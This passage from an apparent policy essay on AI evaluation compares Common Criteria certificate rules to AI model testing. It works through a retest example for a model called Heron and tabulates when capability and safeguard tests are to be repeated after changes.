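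A Common Criteria certificate applies to a specific version of a product. A manufacturer that changes the product writes an analysis of the effects. The certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major change needs a new evaluation. Certificates normally stay on the main list for five years. Five years would be far too long for AI, and a developer's own analysis would be less reliable because the effects of extra training are so unpredictable.

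A short retest would be better evidence than the developer's opinion. Suppose an update lets Heron complete a tenth of the tasks it used to fail. If testers rerun a random 60 of the 180 tasks, Heron will have failed about 39 of them before. The chance that it still fails all 39 is 0.9^39, or less than 2%. One new success could be luck, so the testers would read the transcript and try the task several more times before deciding whether to repeat the whole test.

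How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test of what the model can do | Test of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| New filter, same weights and tools | Still valid | Repeat |
| Better tools or more time per task | Rerun a sample with the new set-up | Rerun a sample |
| Further training | Rerun a sample, then everything if the results have shifted | Repeat |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | Still valid | Repeat immediately |
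| The expiry date passes | Repeat with current tools | Repeat with current attacks |

For this to work, each report has to identify the exact weights, tools and safeguards the testers used, and the developer has to tell governments when it changes them. Open-weight models need a larger safety margin from the start, because no government can recall the copies if a later test shows the model has crossed the limit.
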